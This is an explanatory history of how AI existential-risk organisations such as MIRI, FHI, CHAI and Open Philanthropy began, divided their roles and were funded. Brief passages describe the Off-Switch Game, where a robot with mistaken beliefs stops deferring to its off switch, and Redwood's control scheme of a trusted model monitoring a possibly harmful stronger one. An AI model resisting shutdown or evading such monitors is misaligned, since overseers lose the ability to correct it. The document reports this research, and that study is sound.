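# How research on existential risk from AI is organised and funded

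## How the field began and what effective altruism contributed

Since 2000, a small network of institutes, charities and funders has grown out of concern that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity or permanently cripple its future. Its members study how such a disaster might happen, try to design AI systems that would not cause one, and advise governments and companies. Most of the organisations are small, several began inside universities, and they rely mainly on philanthropy. Much of the money since about 2015 has come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good, and journalists and critics often treat the network as a branch of that movement. But the network's ideas and first institutions came earlier and from elsewhere.

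### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term this meaning in 2002. A world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify. A war that killed a billion people would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild, but it would fall under the wider category of global catastrophic risk, which covers very large worldwide harm whether or not humanity could recover. Some researchers prefer the wider term because they can use it without first deciding what humanity's potential consists of.

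AI alignment is technical research on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. AI governance is research and policy work on the laws, institutions and agreements that shape how people build and use AI. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg's (2024) history of the Oxford institute where he worked, describes how his colleagues moved from alignment towards governance. They reasoned that even a complete technical solution might not be enough, because somebody would still have to adopt it.

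Effective altruism, which took its name in 2011, is the use of evidence and reasoning to find how money and careers can do the most good. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. Many effective altruists are longtermists, but many others give to global health or animal welfare instead. People who expect dangerous AI within their lifetimes can worry about it without being effective altruists or longtermists.

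### Seven foundings

Seven organisations make up the early core. The dates and founders below for the first four come from Krakovna's slides, *Organizations focusing on existential risks*, which she wrote at about the time she helped to found the fifth.

| Year | Organisation | Founders | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), at first the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Independent charity, now in Berkeley |
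| 2005 | Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) | Nick Bostrom | Oxford University, until 2024 |
| 2011 | Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) | Seth Baum, Tony Barrett | Dispersed across the United States |
| 2012 | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) | Jaan Tallinn, Martin Rees, Huw Price | Cambridge University |
| 2014 | Future of Life Institute (FLI) | Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn, Anthony Aguirre, Victoria Krakovna, Meia Chita-Tegmark | Independent charity, at first in the Boston area |
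| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | Stuart Russell | University of California, Berkeley |
| 2017 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) | Andrew Critch | Independent charity, Berkeley |

Yudkowsky founded MIRI as the Singularity Institute, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins, to speed up the arrival of advanced AI. He later came to fear that a system far more intelligent than people might not share their interests, and from 2005 the institute, by then in Silicon Valley, worked on that danger. It sold its old name in December 2012 and took its present one a month later.

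FHI began more conventionally, though Sandberg still finds it surprising that it was founded at all. Academic funders like prestige, a track record, a clear target and a disciplinary home, and the new institute had none of these. Its funding for the first years came from a new interdisciplinary school at Oxford backed by James Martin, a wealthy benefactor who thought the twenty-first century would be "make or break". FHI then employed three salaried researchers besides its director.

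Later founders relied on the earlier ones. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's administrator, did much of the work to set up CSER in Cambridge and became its founding executive director. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped to start both CSER and FLI. Krakovna ended her slides with a plan for an East Coast hub that would bring in people from Harvard and MIT, cooperate with its "sister organizations" and take on advocacy and conferences as well as research. GCRI was somewhat separate from the others, and Baum and Barrett built it with ties to the Society for Risk Analysis, a professional body for people who study all kinds of hazards. BERI, the last to be founded, gives university groups administrative help.

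### Was effective altruism the source?

Seventeen people chose the name "effective altruism" by vote on 3 December 2011, according to *The Definition of Effective Altruism* by William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to start the movement. They belonged to two young Oxford projects: Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. The projects needed a name for their joint legal home, which became the Centre for Effective Altruism. By then MIRI had existed for eleven years and FHI for six.

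Effective altruism began before it had a name, but still after FHI. GiveWell, the charity evaluator that became one of the movement's pillars, opened in 2007, and Giving What We Can opened in 2009. The phrase itself also appeared first among people concerned with AI risk. Jeff Kaufman, who blogged about the search for a name, later noted in *A Name for a Movement?* that Yudkowsky had written "effective altruist" in a 2007 post on Overcoming Bias. FHI had started that blog the year before, and it later gave rise to LessWrong, the forum where much of the early argument about AI risk took place. Nobody has shown that the seventeen people who voted on the movement's name took the phrase from there.

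The ideas came partly from transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond present human limits. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and his 2002 paper on existential risk appeared in a journal originally called the *Journal of Transhumanism*. The Singularity Institute's annual Singularity Summit, which began in 2006 with early funding from the investor Peter Thiel, attracted the same audience. FHI's first major project, with European Union funding, was on the ethics of human enhancement, the use of drugs or devices to make healthy people more capable.

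The field's other origin was academic philosophy, with some physics. In 2005 Bostrom and Tegmark published a paper in *Nature* on how to put an upper bound on the risk of unknown cosmic disasters, allowing for the fact that only survivors can make the estimate. In 2008 FHI held a conference on global catastrophic risk, and Bostrom co-edited a book with that title. Yudkowsky spoke at the conference, where AI was one topic among several. According to Sandberg, AI became a main subject of FHI's research only after 2009, when the AI chapter of a book Bostrom was writing on existential risk outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*, his 2014 bestseller.

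So the field looks more like one of the sources of effective altruism than a product of it. Toby Ord, who founded Giving What We Can, was also an FHI researcher. Sandberg writes that the movement took existential risk and other ideas from FHI, and that FHI learned from the movement to choose topics by counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens with a piece of work and what would have happened without it. He has a stake in this history and warns that his account is not unbiased, but the dates support his order of events. Krakovna's slides also suggest that the field came first. Her map of the field around 2014 included the Federation of American Scientists, the nanotechnology enthusiasts of the Foresight Institute, and one or two organisations that appeared defunct, but none that effective altruists had founded.

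GiveWell, effective altruism's own charity evaluator, declined to recommend the field's oldest organisation, the Singularity Institute, which is the best evidence against the usual story of how the field began. GiveWell (2010) reported in June of that year that its co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors, though he planned to learn more and to attend that year's Summit. In May 2012 he posted a longer assessment on LessWrong. *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) argued that the institute's claims about the importance of its work were wrong and badly argued, that the work might even make an AI disaster more likely, and that the institute's structure and staff did not suit the task. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft and replied that the complaints were either correct, especially those about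 past competence, or incorrect but never properly answered in writing. Karnofsky printed this reply at the top of the post.

### An argument, recruits and shared rooms

Part of that quarrel was over why people should care about existential risk, and effective altruists did a good deal to change how people in the field made the case. The original argument comes from Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", which concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters far more than speeding up expansion into space. Suppose that the value of the future is the sum of the good lives in it. The reachable universe could support an enormous number of such lives, so every year of delay in spreading outwards loses some of them. But if the future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses about one per cent of its value, while extinction loses all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction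 by one percentage point is then worth as much as avoiding a ten-million-year delay.

Anyone who rejects adding up value across possible people can reject the argument at its first step. Those who accept it face a second difficulty. With so much value at stake, almost any probability of success, however tiny, seems to justify almost any donation. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger persuades a man to hand over his wallet by promising him an astronomically large reward. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the MIRI supporters he had met thought the goal mattered so much that even an infinitesimal chance of success made MIRI the best charity. He had rejected that reasoning in 2012, when he also noted that MIRI's own representatives did not want support on such terms.

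Effective altruists contributed a way of comparing causes that did not have to rely on tiny probabilities. Ord had shown that health programmes in poor countries differ in cost-effectiveness by several orders of magnitude, so a donor who chooses carelessly can easily lose 99 per cent of the good the money might have done. GiveWell's staff extended the comparison from programmes to whole causes, asking how important, neglected and tractable each problem was. Existential risk did well on importance and neglect. Bostrom's favourite illustration of the neglect, a crude but memorable one, was that a scholarly database held 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. Tractability remained the weak point, and it is still the hardest of the three to judge for AI.

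The movement also supplied people. Nick Beckstead, then a young philosopher, commented under GiveWell's 2010 verdict that he had a lot of questions about existential risks. He later wrote about them at FHI and then awarded grants for Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field. Others took similar paths, including Daniel Dewey, whom FHI hired as a technical researcher in the early 2010s. According to Open Philanthropy, he helped FLI run its first grants competition in 2015 and then became Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk. FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism also ran a joint policy unit, the Global Priorities Project. FHI grew to about 40 staff just before the pandemic, though not only because of the movement, since *Superintelligence* had made the subject famous.

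They also shared buildings. In Oxford, the Centre for Effective Altruism had offices in Littlegate House, where FHI was based for most of its existence, and both later moved to Trajan House. In Berkeley, the team behind LessWrong ran a shared office from 2021 to 2023 for people working on AI risk and on effective altruism. It is impossible to say how much research this produced, but it helps explain why outsiders find the organisations hard to tell apart.

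### From GiveWell Labs to Coefficient Giving

Effective altruism's largest contribution was money. In 2011 Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, were setting up a foundation called Good Ventures and looking for advice. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, they met GiveWell's staff, and the two groups started GiveWell Labs, a joint project that could look into any cause, while GiveWell itself kept to well-tested health charities. The Labs team turned to global catastrophic risks in 2013. In August 2014 the project was renamed the Open Philanthropy Project, partly, as GiveWell (2014) explained, because it was becoming extremely different from the search for evidence-backed charities that serve the global poor. It separated from GiveWell in June 2017 and dropped "Project" from its name in late 2019.

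Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in March 2015, less than three years after Karnofsky's post. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* dates its first large grant in the area, $1,186,000 to FLI, to that August. The grant supported a programme that effective altruists had not started. In January 2015 FLI had gathered AI researchers at a conference in Puerto Rico, after which Elon Musk gave it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. FLI offered about $6 million of this in an open competition, which drew nearly 300 applicants. Open Philanthropy's staff followed the reviewing, judged that good proposals would go unfunded, and added money. The grant also helped FLI work around a condition that Musk's money be paid out in equal parts over three years. Without the grant, FLI could not have spent all of Musk's money if any of the winning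 projects ran for only one or two years.

The competition funded 37 projects, including one at MIRI and others led by Russell and by Paul Christiano. It appealed to the funder because nobody had formally offered mainstream academics grants for AI safety before. Open Philanthropy's staff made a more modest case for the cause than the arguments about infinitesimal chances. They thought that systems able to match people at a wide range of mental tasks could plausibly arrive this century, and that these systems might do great harm through misuse or accident.

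The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), by contrast, was launched with the movement's money. On 29 August 2016 it announced that Open Philanthropy had awarded $5,555,550 over five years to start the centre under Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. This was the funder's biggest grant in the field to date, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a press article from that autumn. Russell already had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from the US defence research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust in Britain. But he had committed most of this money or soon would, and Open Philanthropy understood that he would not have announced a centre without substantial new funding. He estimated that the centre could spend $1.5–2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year.

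Open Philanthropy knew of no other donor likely to provide funding soon, although Russell had an application for a large federal grant pending. This is the funder's own account of its importance, but the figures make it believable. Open Philanthropy's staff hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would make AI safety a normal part of computer science. They also forecast a 50 per cent chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation in the field.

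Open Philanthropy also greatly increased FHI's funding. From 2005 to 2016 the institute received a little over £4 million, of which, by Sandberg's figures, 60 per cent came from the Martin School, 20 per cent from the insurer Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and then £13.3 million in 2018, a single grant about three times as large as the previous eleven years' funding. The freedom that came with the money may have mattered as much as the amount. When money was short, FHI staff had complained that without unrestricted funds they had to chase academic grants and do less relevant work to satisfy them, and that donors might then hold that work against them. Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder had once advised donors against giving to MIRI, gave MIRI about $2.1 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020.

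In November 2025 Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) gives three reasons for the change. The staff had worked mostly for one foundation and now advised several donors, people kept confusing the organisation with better-known ones, and "Open" had stood for a degree of transparency that the staff no longer practised. In the early days they published notes of nearly every conversation with an expert. The reasons do not include a wish to get away from effective altruism, and the staff still choose causes by importance, neglect and tractability. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's report on the change listed the effective altruism community among the things the organisation has funded.

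### Founders from outside, and the label today

Several of the best-known founders took up the subject independently of effective altruism. Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, published a book in 2003 in which he gave civilisation even odds of surviving the century. Price, a Cambridge philosopher, traced his interest to a taxi ride with Tallinn in Copenhagen in 2011. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, had been writing about doomsday with Bostrom since 2005. Russell gave the keynote at an FHI conference in Oxford in 2013. Open Philanthropy's staff backed him partly because they knew of no other mainstream academic of his seniority who cared as much about the risks that worried them.

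Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, describes CHAI's origins differently. Belfield, a researcher at CSER, counts it, along with OpenAI and the AI Now Institute, among the groups that AI researchers and their allies set up to influence their own field. He also treats the Puerto Rico conference as a landmark. Both accounts of CHAI's origins are right, because an AI professor wanted the centre and a funder that came out of effective altruism paid for most of it.

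CSER, FLI, CHAI and GCRI now describe themselves by their subject matter and don't mention effective altruism. GCRI's name also refers to the broader category of global catastrophic risk. This is only weak evidence that they have distanced themselves from the movement. In 2008, for instance, GCRI's Baum helped create Felicifia, a web forum for utilitarians where several future effective altruists met. MIRI has moved away more visibly. In 2015 it still explained its work in effective altruist terms, but since 2024 it has focused on persuading governments and the public to halt the race to smarter-than-human AI. The sharpest break came from two individual researchers, Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER. In 2021 they attacked what they called the field's "techno-utopian approach", meaning its roots in transhumanism, longtermism and the kind of utilitarianism that adds up value across all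 possible lives. They wanted the field to have more than one theory of what it was trying to prevent, and to decide more democratically how to respond.

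## Choosing a role: what each organisation does

The seven early organisations grew out of the same few conferences and friendships, but they do very different jobs. FHI employed philosophers to do research, while FLI is best known for its open letters. Anyone founding another organisation has to choose its role, based partly on what they believe about the danger and partly on what other groups, AI companies and governments already do.

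### The kinds of work

Working out the concepts is the cheapest role for an organisation to take on. In the early 2000s nobody had settled what counted as an existential risk or why a very capable machine might be dangerous, and a handful of salaried philosophers could make progress on both questions. Every other group can then use a good concept for free. But donors may have to wait a decade to find out whether a concept is any good.

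Technical research appeals to people who think the main problem is that nobody knows how to control advanced AI. Other researchers can often check its results by experiment. Technical research costs more than philosophy, because machine-learning researchers can earn large salaries in industry and experiments need computing power. It can also backfire. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell.

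People tend to prefer governance research if they expect companies to race ahead regardless of what technical researchers find. Officials seldom have time to work out, say, how one country could check what another is running in its data centres. A group that has already worked this out can matter a great deal if a minister asks for an answer, though that may never happen.

A few centres study many hazards together. In an interview for Feder's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026), S. M. Amadae, the director of CSER, argued that a volcanic eruption, climate change and a nuclear winter could all cause food shortages, so one remedy may help with all three. Daniel Holz, who founded the Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) at the University of Chicago, added that worries about AI generally involve AI combined with something else, such as nuclear command or cyberattacks.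 That is true of many AI risks, but not of the one that most worries MIRI, a hostile system much more intelligent than people, against which food reserves would be little use.

Public advocacy suits people who think that reducing the risk depends on a political decision. It is fast, and it reaches people who don't read research papers. But its effects are hard to measure, and a campaign whose claims turn out to be wrong can damage the credibility of other groups in the field.

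Training increases the number of people who can do the field's other work. If a course costs as much as one researcher and brings in three who would otherwise have worked on something unrelated, it adds more researchers than hiring would for the same money. The gain is smaller if some of them would have entered the field anyway, as keen applicants might.

Evaluation, the newest of these jobs, means testing what AI models can do and how they behave, for example whether a model can carry out a cyberattack or will deceive its users. Companies and regulators want the results, which gives evaluators influence that outside critics lack. But evaluators usually depend on companies for early access to models, and they may find nothing dangerous only because they didn't look hard enough.

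### What the early organisations produced

| Organisation | Main question | Method | Typical output | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | How can humanity avoid building a superintelligence it cannot control? | Mathematics until about 2022, now policy work and publicity | A bestselling book, a draft treaty | Active, with 26 people in spring 2026 |
| FHI | What could end or transform humanity's future? | Philosophy, later also technical and policy research | Concepts, books, papers | Closed in April 2024 |
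| GCRI | How likely are global catastrophes, and what would reduce them? | Risk and decision analysis | Models, surveys, policy papers | Small, under Seth Baum |
| CSER | How do extreme risks interact? | Research across disciplines | Papers, workshops, teaching | Active under S. M. Amadae |
| FLI | How can society steer powerful technologies away from disaster? | Advocacy and grants | Open letters, company ratings | Active |
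| CHAI | How can machines serve preferences they do not fully know? | Academic computer science | Papers, trained researchers | Active under Stuart Russell |
| BERI | What do university groups need that universities supply slowly? | Administrative help | Staff, equipment, services | Active |

"The Unilateralist's Curse" (2016), by Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg, is an example of FHI's conceptual work. It considers cases in which several people can each take the same action alone. Suppose ten laboratories have all learned how to make a dangerous pathogen, and publishing the method would do more harm than good. Each laboratory weighs the matter honestly but has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to publish. If only one laboratory knew the method, the chance of publication would be 10 per cent. With ten, it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, because one mistaken laboratory is enough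 to make the method public.

So the decision tends to fall to whoever is most optimistic, even if nobody is reckless. The three authors proposed that people in this position should give weight to what the others think and hold back if most of them would. The figure of 65 per cent assumes that the laboratories make their mistakes independently, but laboratories that read the same literature will often make the same mistake, which lowers the figure. The reverse problem arises when any member of a group can veto an action, because the most pessimistic member will block some good ones. Developing the idea required no equipment, and it applies just as well to AI companies deciding whether to release a model.

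CHAI's best-known research is about machines that are uncertain about what people want. In "The Off-Switch Game" (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell asked when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action worth *u* to the person, but it does not know *u*. It can act at once, which is worth the average of *u* under its current beliefs. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and let the person decide. A person who knows what they want will allow the action only when *u* is positive, so the third choice is worth the average of max(*u*, 0), which is never lower than the value of either other choice.

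Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and deferring to the person is worth 6. The advantage comes entirely from the robot's uncertainty and the person's good judgement. A robot that was certain of the action's value would gain nothing by deferring. If the person chose wrongly four times in ten, deferring would be worth 3.6 − 1.6 = 2, the same as acting at once. With a less reliable person, the robot would do better to ignore the switch.

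In 2017 Ryan Carey, then working with MIRI, took the objection further by showing that if programmers make a mistake in setting up the robot's beliefs about what people value, it can become confidently wrong and stop deferring to people when they most need the off switch. The original result gives a reason to build machines that are uncertain about what people value, but it does not guarantee that they will stay obedient. AI companies have not adopted the framework as their main way of training language models. CHAI's members publish a great deal, by no means all of it about catastrophe. CHAI also trains researchers, and several of its doctoral students went on to run safety groups elsewhere.

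GCRI uses methods from engineers who study reactor accidents. In 2017 Barrett and Baum published a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by an AI system that repeatedly improves itself. A fault tree shows the disaster at the top and the events that could combine to cause it below. If the disaster happens only when several events all occur, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. With made-up figures, if there is a 30 per cent chance that someone builds such a system, a 50 per cent chance that its aims are harmful and a 40 per cent chance that containment fails, the chance of disaster is 6 per cent. Halving any one of these probabilities halves the total, so a decision-maker can use the tree to compare otherwise unrelated precautions. Simple multiplication gives the wrong answer when one cause, such as a race between companies, makes all three events more likely at once. Barrett and Baum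 set out the tree's structure but left the probabilities for later work, which was sensible, since nobody has good data for them.

CSER researchers look for places where hazards meet. In a 2021 paper on volcanic risk, Lara Mani, Asaf Tzachor and Paul Cole identified seven "pinch points" where a moderate eruption could disrupt shipping, air traffic or undersea cables that much of the world relies on. One is Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A list of the biggest volcanoes would miss several of these places. Other work is more practical. According to Feder, one CSER researcher developed a bond index to help big investors see where their money goes, and others have worked inside government agencies on arms control and online regulation. In role-playing exercises with military leaders, Amadae found it "eye-opening" how easily the players let themselves be persuaded to buy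 more types of weapons.

CSER now also teaches. About 30 students from 14 countries finished its first master's course, in global risk and resilience, in July 2026, and its first doctoral students are due in autumn 2027. Amadae, a political scientist who works on nuclear war, came from Helsinki in March 2025, according to *Sonja Amadae*, published by the Institute for Technology and Humanity, CSER's parent institute at Cambridge. CSER's undated *About us* page lists a full-time team of fourteen, which may be out of date.

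FLI works on public opinion. In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, it published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Russell, Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, but no company paused. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a young organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It called for no specific action. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had not signed FLI's letter, signed this statement.

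The heads of the leading companies could more easily endorse the weaker text, which expressed a worry, than the stronger one, which made a demand, but both had value. The weaker text let politicians discuss extinction without embarrassment, and the stronger one made a pause an option governments might consider. In October 2025 FLI went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost everything, until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed this call, including Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. FLI also grades AI companies' safety practices and makes grants, including some to XLab in Chicago.

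### MIRI's change of course

MIRI is the clearest case of an organisation abandoning one role for another. From 2013 its main programme was "agent foundations", the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner should make decisions when it cannot compute everything and is itself part of the world it reasons about. MIRI's researchers started with mathematics rather than real software because they thought testing would never be enough unless someone could say, at least in theory, what a trustworthy superintelligence would be.

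Their best-known result is "Logical Induction", which Scott Garrabrant, Andrew Critch and three colleagues published in 2016. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, so it cannot describe a mathematician who is 70 per cent sure of an unproved conjecture. The five researchers treated degrees of belief as prices in a market, where a ticket on the conjecture costs 70 cents and pays a dollar if someone proves it. They found an algorithm that sets these prices so that no trader with limited computing time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. The mathematics is elegant, but the algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

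In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to new research that needed more engineering. By December 2020 Nate Soares, then its director, wrote that this push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan. In 2023 it announced that Malo Bourgon, who had run day-to-day operations, had taken over the senior role as chief executive, and that Soares had become president. MIRI published its new strategy in January 2024.

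Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* gives two reasons for the change. The first is that hope for a technical solution had fallen. Bourgon thought researchers at MIRI and elsewhere had made far less progress than the problem needed, and GPT-4 had impressed some of his colleagues more than they expected. In a poll that autumn, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until human-level AI. The second reason is that hope for politics had risen. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* calling for a worldwide moratorium was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and Bourgon attended a US Senate forum where the majority leader opened by asking the guests for their probability of doom.

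MIRI's new aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Failing that, it wanted governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop development later if they decided they must. Bourgon wrote that these efforts seemed very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed worse.

That argument is about relative odds, and someone can accept MIRI's pessimism and still reject its conclusion. One colleague did so in a footnote to the announcement. The colleague thought research remained MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and that persuading AI companies and building a scientific consensus would achieve more over the next one to three years than hoping for regulation. In the colleague's view, regulators lacked technical evidence and workable safety standards. Readers on the Effective Altruism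 Forum mostly welcomed the change, but one feared that MIRI would gain little political influence and would only put people off technical research.

Stewart, who had just joined the communications team, soon announced a new MIRI group for technical governance research and two senior hires. One of the hires, Duleba (2024), wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that MIRI wanted to convince the major powers to shut down worldwide development of frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems.

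The main product so far is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. They argue that engineers grow modern AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece, so nobody can specify or reliably inspect the goals a system ends up with. In their view, a superintelligence whose goals conflicted even slightly with human survival would pursue them at people's expense, and people would not get a second attempt at building it safely. Critics who expect gradual progress reply that developers will first learn from the failures of weaker systems. Much of the dispute is about whether those lessons would still hold for a system powerful enough to defeat humanity.

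The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI (2025) reported that some journalists called it a must-read, others dismissed it, and several members of Congress said it had affected their thinking. MIRI wrote this account for a fundraising appeal, but also said there that it was too early to judge the book's impact. The authors did not expect to make money from the book, and promoting it cost far more than it earned.

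Alongside the book, MIRI's governance researchers wrote a draft treaty to show what a worldwide halt would involve. They also took part in the working groups for the European Union's code of practice on AI, and Bourgon testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. According to MIRI's June newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), the same researchers had compared four possible futures for AI governance and concluded that only a halt avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. They had six papers accepted for a workshop at one of that summer's main machine-learning conferences. MIRI's writers had also started AI StopWatch, a daily news service, in the hope that readers who come for its coverage of jobs, privacy and robots will also read about extinction.

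MIRI's *Team* page listed 26 people in spring 2026. Most worked on communications, governance or operations, but they still included Benya Fallenstein, who had co-written the agent foundations agenda with Soares. Large gifts early in the year had roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. In October it updated a memo collecting Chinese statements in favour of international cooperation, an answer to the common objection that China would never agree to a halt.

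It is still hard to say whether the change was right. In June 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI company, wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause frontier development. This option is close to Bourgon's off switch, but many other people had argued for the same thing, and nobody has shown that MIRI's work led to Anthropic's statement.

### The later specialists

While MIRI was changing roles, newer organisations were taking on narrower ones. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) studies how governments and companies might manage advanced AI, and it trains people who go on to work in policy. It began inside FHI and left in 2021, partly to have more independence from the university and partly so that its founder, Allan Dafoe, could take a job at DeepMind. Ben Garfinkel took over from him.

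METR, a Berkeley charity, tests how much work AI systems can do unaided. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI, started it as a team within another research group, and it became independent in 2023. It is best known for rating each model by how long a person would need to do the tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

Redwood Research works on "AI control", which means getting useful work out of a model safely even if the model is trying to cause harm. In one scheme, a weaker but more trusted model reads everything the stronger one writes and passes the most suspicious parts to a person. If this works, developers can use the stronger model before solving alignment, but it relies on the weaker model detecting the stronger one's harmful behaviour. MIRI helped set up a shared office for Redwood and other groups, and Bourgon often sent it researchers who did not fit MIRI's unusual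 programme.

The Center for AI Safety, led by Dan Hendrycks, builds tests of AI systems in addition to having published its one-sentence statement. It has also lent computing power to academics who could not otherwise afford large experiments.

FAR.AI, founded in 2022, looks for weaknesses in systems that seem reliable. Its researchers helped train a program that beat a superhuman Go-playing AI in more than 97 per cent of games by steering it into odd positions that an amateur could handle. Adam Gleave, a former CHAI doctoral student, is its chief executive. The organisation had 15 researchers in January 2026 and planned to have more than 30 within a year, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

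Two more organisations mainly train people. MATS, which grew out of a Stanford initiative for students, pairs aspiring researchers with experienced mentors for several months. Several hundred people have taken part since 2021. BlueDot Impact, in London, runs shorter online courses for thousands of people, many of whom are still deciding whether to enter the field. A BlueDot course can lead to a place at MATS, and then perhaps to a job at Redwood or in an AI company.

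### Overlaps and gaps

Most of these organisations do more than one kind of work. FAR.AI, which already ran a shared office in Berkeley, planned to expand with a governance team, places for more than 20 research fellows a year and a third annual workshop. A notice in *Open Thread 413* on the blog Astral Codex Ten advertised MIRI's technical governance fellowship for early 2026. XLab has taken more than 100 students through a ten-week summer programme since 2022.

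Research organisations have good reasons to take on training and policy work too. A fellowship lets an organisation see someone's work before hiring them, and a technical group often understands a proposed safety rule better than the people drafting it. But training is now the most crowded of the roles. Another fellowship can help if the field is short of trainees, but not if it is short of jobs and senior people to supervise them, so anyone planning one should first find out which is the case.

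The gaps are mostly in work that the early organisations used to do. Until it closed, FHI was the only place where a philosopher could spend years on a question that had no name yet, with a policy researcher and a computer scientist nearby. Its staff also tested language models before specialist evaluators existed. In 2021, Stephanie Lin and Owain Evans of FHI and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI asked several models questions that invite common misconceptions, and found that the larger models tended to repeat more of them.

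GovAI took over FHI's governance work. Forethought, a small charity that studies how the world might manage the arrival of superintelligence, has taken on part of FHI's conceptual work. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* lists research on AI-enabled coups, the rights of digital beings and who should govern space. These topics are typical of FHI's work, though Forethought focuses more on AI and its effects than FHI did.

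MIRI now supports only a little technical research, so a mathematician who wants to work on agent foundations has fewer obvious employers than in 2016. This gap matters only if the approach could have worked, and its main sponsor stopped believing that it would work in time. Feder also found only a handful of centres that work across many hazards, since most researchers prefer to study one threat, such as nuclear war or climate change.

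### What companies and governments took over

When FLI held its first grants competition in 2015, hardly anyone at an AI company worked full-time on preventing a catastrophe. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have since built safety teams, which can study the most capable models and use far more computing power than any charity can buy. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced the method of training on human ratings in 2017. An outside group that wants to improve on today's training methods therefore competes for recruits with better-equipped teams.

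Companies can also abandon research they have promised to support. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on controlling superintelligence, but dissolved the team within a year. Employees may hesitate to publish results that embarrass their employer, and they are unlikely to campaign for the employer to stop. Outside groups can do both, and they can pursue ideas that no company expects to use soon, as CHAI did with the off switch.

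Governments entered the field in November 2023, when Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute. The British institute recruited technical staff on a scale that few charities could match and tested models before their release. In 2025, as their governments put more weight on national security and competitiveness, the British institute became the AI Security Institute and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These changes show that a public body's priorities can shift with its ministers. But the institutes supply some of the technical evidence that MIRI's dissenting colleague had found missing.

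Outside evaluators still have a role, but it has changed. Charities are no longer the only ones testing models for dangerous abilities, so they now have to justify their work by inventing better tests or checking the claims companies make about their own tests. FAR.AI's new governance team plans to work with the government institutes on ways to verify those claims.

Some of the money for such work comes from AI companies. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, AI developers and philanthropists set up a fund of more than $10 million in late 2023, partly to support independent evaluations. A group that takes this money may still report honestly, but it will continue to need access to the same companies' models. MIRI's present work needs no such access, so it can ask for things that an evaluator might be reluctant to raise.

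## Choosing a legal home: university institute or independent charity

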